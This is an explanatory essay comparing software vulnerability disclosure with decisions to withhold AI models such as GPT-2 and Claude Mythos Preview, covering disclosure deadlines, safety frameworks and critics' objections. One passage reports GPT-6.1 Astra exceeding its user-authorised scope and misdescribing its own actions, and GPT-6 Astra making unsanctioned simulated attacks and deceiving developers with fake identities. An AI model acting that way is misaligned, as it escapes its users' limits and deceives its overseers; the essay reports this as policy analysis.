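# Responsible disclosure of AI models: what it requires and who should assess it

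## Responsible disclosure in software security and what the phrase covers in AI

In software security, responsible disclosure means telling a program's maker privately about a newly found flaw, allowing time for a repair, and then publishing the details. Many security organisations now call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for reasons that are also relevant to AI.

AI developers have borrowed the phrase "responsible disclosure" from software security and use it for something different, withholding a finished model they consider dangerous. OpenAI used it in 2019 for its decision not to release the largest version of GPT-2, a text-writing model, to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, about 50 according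 to Quartz (2026), for defensive work. People disagree about whether such decisions count as responsible disclosure. Some would leave that judgement to the developer, some want independent experts or governments to make it, and some critics say that a developer who withholds a model has disclosed nothing. Any answer depends on what responsible disclosure requires in software security.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

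Suppose a researcher discovers that a specially built video file can make a popular media player run any code the file's author chooses. An attacker who knew this could take over the computer of anyone who opened the file, and users would have no defence until a corrected version was released.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which mediates between researchers and software makers, describes the ideal process in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The researcher works out who makes the player and reports the flaw to that company, the vendor. The vendor checks the report and quickly acknowledges it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies suggest two to three business days for this first reply in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The vendor then tells the researcher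 how and by when it will patch the flaw, and the two agree to publish on the same day. The researcher may test the patch. Shortly before the agreed date, each side drafts a public notice and shows it to the other, and the vendor may pass the patch early to firms that build the player's code into their own products. Both sides then publish, and users learn what to install. The flaw then gets an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

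Finders set deadlines because nothing in that sequence forces the vendor to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, adopted a "90+30" rule in 2021. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explains that the vendor has 90 days to fix the flaw. Project Zero then holds back the details for 30 more days while users install the patch, but only if the vendor met the deadline.

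*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of model release, describes the industry norm for disclosure as 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension. CERT/CC (2000) set a shorter deadline, announcing that it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch was available. It keeps that rule today, with exceptions for unusual cases. According to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, 45 days is already hard for a large organisation to meet, and CERT/CC doubts that a tighter limit would help. The policy also sees a risk in keeping unfixed flaws quiet because, in CERT/CC's experience, people who find flaws and see no orderly route to publication often feel they must publish on their own to force the vendor to act.

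If the vendor never answers, the researcher can publish alone or take the case to a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC or CISA. CERT/CC recommends that researchers who publish alone send the vendor a draft first. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, CISA catalogues the report, studies the flaw with the vendor, helps arrange a fix, gives users time to apply it where possible, and then notifies the public. If the vendor stays silent or will not agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to contact the vendor, even if there is no patch.

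Besides pursuing vendors that don't respond, coordinators help when one flaw affects many vendors' products, and when a researcher and a vendor disagree about whether a flaw is real or how serious it is. In such disputes, CERT/CC may be able to do its own testing. Software security therefore already has a role for an outside judge of danger, though the parties normally have to request one.

AI is weakening the assumptions behind all these timetables. According to Landolt and colleagues, disclosure works when attackers do not yet know of the flaw, the vendor can patch it before someone else finds it, and users have time to update before attackers can turn the patch into an attack. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Silvanovich also considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume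 that attackers need no time to turn a patch into an attack. Project Zero therefore dropped the extra 30 days in November 2026. It now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not they are fixed, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It chose gradual steps because vendors warned that a sudden cut would reveal unpatched flaws to attackers.

Three days later, Anthropic, which uses its models to search other people's software for flaws, announced a steeper cut. According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), from January 2027 it will allow 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for the rest, and will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a response. The two organisations differ on what to do after a patch. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before it publishes full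 technical details, while Silvanovich thinks such a pause can create "a false sense of secrecy". If attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, Anthropic's pause gives users very little protection.

### Full disclosure and the word "responsible"

Under the rival practice, full disclosure, the finder publishes the details to everyone at once, without a private stage. The security technologist Bruce Schneier defends it in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argues that vendors treat flaws as a public-relations problem because an insecure product mostly hurts its users, not its maker. By his account, when researchers reported flaws privately, vendors ignored the reports and sometimes threatened to sue. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but left out the details, vendors called it theoretical. Vendors started to fix flaws once researchers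 published everything. Schneier accepts that giving vendors a head start is a good idea, but only as long as the threat of full disclosure remains.

One objection to publishing a flaw is that it informs attackers as well as users, and attackers can do more with the information until a patch exists. CERT/CC makes roughly this point when it warns against needlessly announcing flaws that nobody is yet exploiting. Schneier concedes the risk but thinks the benefits usually exceed it. His essay offers a story rather than data, and he writes as an advocate. Still, CERT/CC, which does not favor instant publication, describes the same pressure from finders who publish to coerce vendors. On either view, private reporting works partly because someone other than the vendor can make the flaw public.

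Microsoft stopped using the word "responsible" for disclosure in July 2010. In *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), the company complained that the ongoing dispute between the two camps was getting in the way of protecting customers. A companion post, Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), quotes Chris Wysopal of the security firm Veracode, who found the old word "too loaded". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* says that each side applies its own values, with vendors calling it irresponsible to publish without a patch and finders calling it irresponsible to patch slowly.

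An outsider can check whether a disclosure was "coordinated" by finding out whether the parties talked to each other and agreed on a plan. "Responsible" is a judgment, and a developer that applies the word to its own decision is judging its own conduct. That is more or less why the security field stopped using the term.

### What the practice depends on

Private reporting makes sense when the report goes to someone who can fix the problem. The media player's vendor can change the code, and the flaw no longer affects users once they install the new version. If no one can fix the problem, a private warning may still help people protect themselves in other ways, but the danger remains.

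The secrecy also ends, usually on a date that the parties know in advance and that the vendor does not control alone. Project Zero made exceptions to its deadline for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor hardware, and Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows an extra 14 days to a software maintainer who is making progress. Anthropic shortens its target to seven days when there is evidence that attackers are already using a flaw. Organisations also miss their own deadlines. Anthropic admitted in November 2026 that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day limit without publication, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Outsiders can hold the company to account for missing the deadline only because it had stated one.

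Flaws are still published after they have been patched. CISA and its partners tell vendors not to fix flaws silently, because far fewer users install an update if they aren't told what it is for. Publication also lets customers judge their own risk and compare vendors.

Much can be public before that point, including the fact that a secret exists and when it is due to end. In 2025 Project Zero began to announce, within about a week of each report, which vendor and product the report concerned and when the deadline would expire, without giving technical details. Anthropic publishes a "hash" for each finding, a string of characters computed from the finding's text. The string does not reveal the finding, but once the details are published, anyone can use it to check that the company has not altered them.

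### A flaw in a model, a flaw found by a model, and the model itself

In AI, people speak of disclosing all three of these, and the rules for one do not carry over neatly to the others.

A typical flaw in a model is a prompt that gets it to give instructions its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for a "responsible disclosure process" in which developers tell one another about significant risks and the remedies they have found. The analogy with software is fairly good here, since the developer can usually act on the report.

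*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) sets out the limits of applying software disclosure practices to AI. Everyone expects a model to make some mistakes, so claims about its flaws need statistical support. A spam filter's maker learns almost nothing from one junk email that gets through, but an easy method for getting past the filter is worth reporting. Repairing a flaw may mean retraining the model or redefining its purpose. Users of a hosted model often cannot see which version they have, so outsiders cannot reproduce a flaw after it is repaired.

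Cattell and colleagues define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw therefore depends heavily on what the developer has written down, so they ask for fuller model cards, the documents in which developers describe what a model is for. They would also widen the official scope when people commonly use a model in unforeseen ways, automate the checking of reports, and set up an independent panel to rule on disputes. The panel matters because a submitter can assemble a set of examples that looks damning but reveals no real fault, and a vendor can dismiss a valid report with statistics that no outsider can verify.

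*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 authors that concentrates on the people who find flaws. Independent researchers lack legal protection and have no shared channel for reports, so many say nothing, and others tell one developer about a flaw that affects several. The proposal includes a standard form that records how to reproduce a flaw and, for bad outputs, how often they occur. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and would pay rewards for finding safety flaws as well as security flaws. A new Disclosure Coordination Center, with a role close to CERT/CC's in software security, would send each report to every affected company and decide how long to withhold sensitive ones from the public. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the 34 authors also want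 governments, when buying systems, to favour those that third parties have evaluated.

When a model finds a flaw in somebody else's software, ordinary coordinated disclosure applies almost unchanged. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers such flaws, including those its AI agents find. Each flaw has someone who could fix it, but models find so many that those people may not have time. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on a few maintainers. It knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real, and Anthropic says this human review limits the pace of disclosure. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as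 a shared response team with a single disclosure process for critical open-source projects. Its founding members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Developers can also let others share a model's findings without giving them permission to share the model. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports such a change at Project Glasswing, the scheme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos. The partners still could not pass on Mythos itself.

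The dispute over responsible disclosure of AI models is about the model itself. The model could help both defenders and attackers, so its developer has to decide who may use it, in what order, and when.

### Ways to release a model

The choice is wider than release or no release.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | All use of the model |
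| Selected partners | Organisations the developer picks | Membership and permitted uses |
| Hosted access with vetting | The public for ordinary tasks, verified users for sensitive ones | Safeguards, user accounts and the service itself |
| General hosted access | Anyone who signs up | The same, but with no check on who is asking for sensitive help |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing about copies that others already hold |

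A developer withholds a model from the public when it limits access to internal use or selected partners. With hosted access, the model runs on computers the developer controls and users send it requests over the internet, so the developer can refuse some requests, close accounts or shut the service down. The developer can also vet users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for instance, adjusts Claude's safeguards for security professionals whose work the safeguards would otherwise restrict.

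Developers can also move from one form to another over time. In a staged release, the developer widens access or publishes larger versions in steps, and looks for harm in between. Landolt and colleagues compare three policies for a model with dangerous cyber skills: an embargo that keeps it from both defenders and attackers, an early release to defenders alone, and a release to everyone at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks, which are rules on which capabilities call for safeguards or a halt. Landolt and colleagues argue that these frameworks determine whether to deploy a model, but not the order or timing of access. A developer that moves too fast can correct most of these steps by narrowing access again, but it cannot do so with open weights because it cannot recall the copies.

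## The case for letting the developer decide

Developers have so far made most of these choices themselves, and GPT-2 is an early case with an unusually full public record. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, having trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It could continue a given opening in coherent prose for a page or more, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the harms that worried the company, including fake news, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse.

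OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper, some code for generating text, and a version of the model about one-twelfth the size, and called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could build the same model, and hoped only to limit who did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It promised to return to the subject in six months. The announcement contained no plan to release the larger versions and no test they would have to pass.

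When OpenAI announced in February that it was withholding the model, it did not say what would end the withholding. Only in May did it introduce what it called "staged release", which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes as a change in the company's stance on withholding. OpenAI's later accounts make the sequence look more deliberate than it was. The company's full report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), says that OpenAI "chose a staged release process" and released the smallest model in February. The OpenAI post that accompanied the final release refers to an "original staged release plan".

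| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A six-month report and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

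The sizes come from Solaiman and colleagues; OpenAI originally listed the two smallest as 117 million and 345 million. The last date comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

### What OpenAI learned in nine months

Between releases, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger versions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the generated text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon examined bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting generated text.

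Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell first tested articles that a person had picked from the model's output. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers found them credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles. Kreps and McCain then had people score text out of 10 without human selection. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Readers who noticed mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

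OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the full model. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI was comparing the full model with a version it had released in August, and that version accounted for most of the rise in credibility. In the post announcing the August release, OpenAI had said that Cornell's early results made it more cautious about releasing language models. A developer that always compares the next release with the last one can reach the full model in steps that each look minor.

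Delay was also supposed to give researchers time to reduce the risk, such as by building detectors. Guessing would tell a model's output from human text 50% of the time. OpenAI's simple detector managed 88% for the smallest model but only 74% for the full model. By November a better detector reached about 95% on the full model, but OpenAI had estimated in August that a system in real use would probably need 99.9% or more. Attackers could also make detection harder by training the model further on one narrow kind of text. When OpenAI tried this with Amazon reviews, one detection method's accuracy fell from 83–85% to 76%. Detection improved during the nine months, but not enough for a website to rely on it alone.

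OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and organised hate. It found people discussing misuse, a few of them with explicit plans, but no one carrying it out. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the original announcement. They accept that such monitoring would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group. Researchers at Middlebury showed that misuse was possible. They trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and got versions that produced propaganda for each ideology.

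None of this shows whether OpenAI was right in February. If nobody misused the smaller versions, the delay may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had rebuilt the model anyway. Opinion at the time was divided. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the choice, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised it. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

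### What the developer has that others lack

The best argument for developer judgement is that the developer is the first to know about a model's dangers. OpenAI could warn about GPT-2 in February 2019 because nobody else had the model. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, grants that developers often know more than their customers about how a model was trained, how to test it and what the early signs of catastrophic risk look like. Developers can therefore act before a dangerous capability spreads, and may stop a release whose dangers customers would notice too late.

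Wang's paper argues that an organisation using an AI system should have the final say over what the system does in its business, because that organisation has to live with the consequences. It promotes a technical scheme to give organisations that control. Even so, Wang would leave developers strong authority over whether dangerous capabilities are released at all. This concession carries some weight because it goes against the paper's general argument.

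A developer can also act where the law is silent. OpenAI held back GPT-2 although no regulator told it to. Some newer laws still start from the developer's own rules. California's SB-53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). What counts as a violation remains unclear.

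Speed and cost are also reasons to let the developer decide. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is a good example of both. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks the model would do without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the launch.

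*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately described what it had done. OpenAI feared the model's own behaviour, rather than misuse by people as with GPT-2, and a developer can try to repair that behaviour before anyone outside has access. OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the failures.

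OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 was expensive. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) reports that the news broke the day before the company's annual developer event and that some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected some people to call the decision a publicity stunt, as they had with GPT-2, but pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. When a company gives up revenue to withhold a model, outsiders have some reason to believe the company is worried.

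The same reasoning gives them much less cause to trust a decision to release. The company's finances favour release anyway, so the decision is weak evidence that the model is safe. Leaving the matter to developers will stop the models that a developer is worried enough to lose money over, but these may not include all the dangerous ones. Jackson similarly argues that even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, competitors that are behind have strong reasons to ignore safety concerns and release their newest models.

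The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes outside experts who mostly welcomed the cancellation, though several were unhappy with how it came about. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" but said that such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail and thought OpenAI was clearly right to hold it back, but added that the published information did not show how likely it was to cause harm.

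OpenAI's standard for releasing a model is also unclear. Barez noted that the company had not publicly defined what it meant by staying in scope or accurate reporting. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model had created fake identities to deceive software developers, although it often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. OpenAI may have had good grounds for releasing one model and stopping the other, but an outsider could not have worked them out from what the company had published.

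### How safety frameworks reach a decision

Developers wrote their safety frameworks partly to settle in advance how to make decisions like this one. The process is roughly the same at each company. Staff test a new model against a threshold for each dangerous capability. If the model crosses one, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards in place before going ahead. Senior executives then judge whether those safeguards are good enough.

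Stelling and colleagues describe how this worked at OpenAI in late 2025. OpenAI had two levels, High and Critical, and defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Staff wrote a Capabilities Report on their test results and a Safeguards Report on the protections they planned. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the reports, assessed the risk that would remain, and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision and could do so without the group. A committee of the board could demand information and reverse the decision. OpenAI required independent security audits for models at the High level, but could choose whether to have third parties check its safeguards against misuse.

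Under the policy Anthropic had in force in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision and reported it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version dated 8 July 2026) sets four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses another if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research seems to be doubling the pace of AI progress.

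Anthropic no longer ties each threshold to a fixed set of safeguards. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe enough, and it publishes its own reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, required the board and the Trust to approve a report if the decision to go ahead rested partly on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that version required an outside review only if the model was "highly capable" and Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Under the July version, Anthropic plans a review by at least one disinterested outside expert for models past the research-automation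 threshold. Outsiders have gained a larger role during 2026, but they examine the company's reasoning and do not decide on the release.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for a version it has since replaced. OpenAI scored 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

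The totals are low because the standard is demanding, as the paper acknowledges. The scores on individual criteria are more useful. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but they scored far lower for specifying what would stop them. None reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

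These scores measure written promises, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI's framework committed the company to sharing test results. The authors also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third in the ranking. Still, anyone wondering how OpenAI reached its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra can learn a fair amount about the procedure from the frameworks, but very little about the standard for deciding.

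### When a company rewrites its own rules

A framework also binds a company only until the company changes it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer, the company had said it would stop scaling or deploying models that approached dangerous thresholds until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

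Anthropic (2026) explained that it made the change because the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

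Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could put in place the safeguards it had envisaged for the most capable models, citing a report by the research organisation RAND which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but it said this would have defeated the purpose.

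Competition was the reason that drew the most attention. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. In its policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. The world might end up less safe as a result. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

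This argument has some merit, since the danger to the public depends on every developer's models and not just on Anthropic's. But the old commitment was supposed to matter when keeping it would be difficult, and Anthropic withdrew it before that happened. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's safety commitments. According to Stelling and colleagues, the 2025 version of the policy already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. If every company ties its standards to its rivals' in this way, each one that lowers them gives the others a reason to do the same.

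In the company's favour, it changed its rules openly and gave reasons that people could dispute. Other companies have changed theirs more quietly. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the three councils that reviewed its decisions with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either set of changes, and point out that without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or weakening its commitments.

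AI changes quickly, so the rules for releasing it need to be open to revision. Software security revises its rules too, and Project Zero has just shortened its deadlines. But those deadlines press other companies to fix their products, so Project Zero gains little by relaxing them, whereas an AI developer that loosens its release rules also loosens a limit on its own sales.

Anthropic accepts much of this objection. It says in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It suggests that, in the shorter term, auditors or standards bodies could review the arguments under voluntary agreements.

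## The objection that withholding a model is not disclosure

A developer could judge a model's dangers correctly, withhold it for good reasons, and still be wrong to call this responsible disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) raised this objection in February 2019, shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-2. EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to OpenAI's use of a security term for something EFF considered unrelated.

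EFF argued that disclosure is meant to make knowledge public within a reasonable time, but OpenAI had offered "no date or plan for final release". EFF said OpenAI was using the language of disclosure to justify withholding research.

The comparison with software disclosure also assumes a vendor who can fix the flaw, and OpenAI had nobody to report to. If the danger is a flood of convincing fake news, no company can issue a patch. EFF thought the weakness lay in society as a whole, so the public needed the information to detect machine-written text or find other ways to cope with it.

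EFF argued that secrecy would make matters worse. It thought no finite period of silence could reduce the risk, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model while most people still understood it poorly. EFF also doubted that any single organisation could objectively assess the ethical and policy effects of its own work. It wanted OpenAI to consult a wider group of researchers and policy experts before deciding whether to withhold a model, and at the very least to give academics the full model. OpenAI had instead shown the full model to a few journalists before the announcement. EFF complained that the press then ran headlines like "Brace for the robot apocalypse", while independent researchers had only a bulleted list of risks.

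EFF was right about the missing date and plan, even though OpenAI eventually released the full model. The claim about secrecy is harder to accept because it depends on nothing useful happening during the wait, and OpenAI's detectors improved somewhat before the full release. EFF's own minimum request, access for academics, would also have kept the model from the public for a while.

### Two essays in The Gradient

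Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, went further than EFF in the magazine's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), arguing for publishing the whole model. Zhang divides dangerous technologies into destructive ones, such as engineered viruses, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. He argues that society can protect itself from the worst destructive technologies only by restricting access to them, while deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them.

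Zhang's main example is Photoshop. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that pictures could be altered. When photo-editing software became available to everybody, people learned to doubt what they saw, and society coped fairly well. On this view, releasing a text generator widely protects the public by teaching people to doubt what they read. Zhang would accept a short delay for the riskier deceptive tools, so that the public could learn about them before anyone misused them. If OpenAI thought GPT-2 was such a tool, Zhang wanted it to commit to a specific release date.

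Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient that OpenAI was right to hold the model back. Zelikman worried less about any one convincing article than about astroturfing, in which someone posts large numbers of fake comments to make an opinion look popular. In the American dispute over net neutrality, fake comments had been easy to spot because they were worded almost identically. A text model can word every comment differently, so even readers who know that fake comments exist can't tell which ones are fake.

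Zelikman also thought adapting would have drawbacks. Websites could verify every user, but people would lose their anonymity. Users could listen only to people they already trusted, which would turn forums into echo chambers. Longer posts would be harder to fake, but only until the models improved.

The two essays are closer on timing than their titles suggest. Zelikman expected others to rebuild GPT-2 within months, and admitted that the governments and large companies with most to gain could do it themselves, but thought the delay would still give lawmakers some opportunity to respond and let the field practise on a case where mistakes would do little harm. Zelikman would probably have supported a delay of a fixed number of months if there were some period within which the law and the AI community would deal with the problem, but did not believe there was one. Zelikman was therefore conceding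 part of EFF's objection, because OpenAI had no end date and its defender could not think of a sensible one.

Zhang's distinction works less well for newer models. In 2019 Zhang could write that most fears of AI misuse concerned deception, with autonomous weapons as the notable exception. But a model that finds ways into computer systems can do damage whether or not its victims have heard of it, because knowing that attackers can break into a hospital's network does not keep them out.

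### Where the software analogy holds

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) found that OpenAI's critics borrowed from software security even more heavily than OpenAI did. Researchers who published similar models argued that attackers would build their own, that knowing about an attack helps people defend against it, and that secrecy gives poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of GPT-2 to show that partial publication was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

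Shevlane and Dafoe explain why publication tends to improve security in software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and it reaches many users automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so publishing it helps them less than it seems to. Outside pressure seems to help too. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure by third parties has greatly sped up companies' patches. Without an easy and effective fix, though, publication may help attackers more than defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in software.

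This also weakens EFF's case for publishing. If GPT-2 had no vendor and no patch, OpenAI was wrong to call its decision responsible disclosure. But without a patch, critics also lose the best security argument for publishing, since they cannot consistently reject OpenAI's analogy to security disclosure and then rely on it themselves.

The analogy fits some models much better than others.

| Feature of software disclosure | Model that writes persuasive text | Model that finds software flaws |
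|---|---|---|
| Someone who can fix the problem | No single vendor, though websites, readers and lawmakers can each do something | The vendor or maintainer of each flawed program |
| A fix | Detectors and public scepticism, both partial | A patch for each known flaw, but none for the model's ability to find more |
| A deadline | No obvious event to tie it to | Standard deadlines for each flaw, but none for the model |
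| Publication | Developers can publish a paper, samples and test results before the model | Finders can publish each flaw after the patch and still keep the model private |

Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws while the public had no access to the model. Mozilla could itself deliver a complete fix for those flaws to its users. A developer that withholds a model while flaws are being patched can also explain what the delay is for, and could even tie the model's release to progress in patching. OpenAI had no comparable event to wait for with GPT-2.

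Most maintainers are slower than Mozilla. Ottenheimer, a blogger critical of Anthropic, noted from an early project update that maintainers had patched only 75 of 530 reported flaws, or 14%. Anthropic said the share was low because most reports were recent, some patches appeared without a public notice, and maintainers already had too much to do. By November the share was still only about one in eight. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of flaw, but maintainers do not seem to be catching up. If Anthropic waited for maintainers to patch every flaw, it might never release the model.

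### Reporting the flaws does not disclose the model

The table's last column mixes the flaws a model finds with the model itself, as people often do. Schneier and Lie (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, write that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to selected defenders is, in many respects, the kind of responsible disclosure that security researchers have long wanted. They also complain that the public has very little evidence for judging the decision to withhold the model. Both remarks can be true, because reporting a flaw well takes different evidence from deciding well whether to withhold a model.

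Suppose a model finds a thousand flaws, its developer reports them all privately, and every vendor issues a patch on time. The developer has followed the security norm for every flaw, but anyone who obtains the model can still use it on programs nobody has checked yet. Schneier and Lie mention industrial control systems, medical devices and the software of regional banks. They expect Mythos to do worse on such unfamiliar code without help, but an attacker who knows the field could supply the knowledge it lacks. Outsiders cannot tell from the patches how many more flaws the model could find, who should have access to it, or when it would be safe to release.

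A developer can also publish a model's findings in full while withholding the model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic had little reason to keep them secret.

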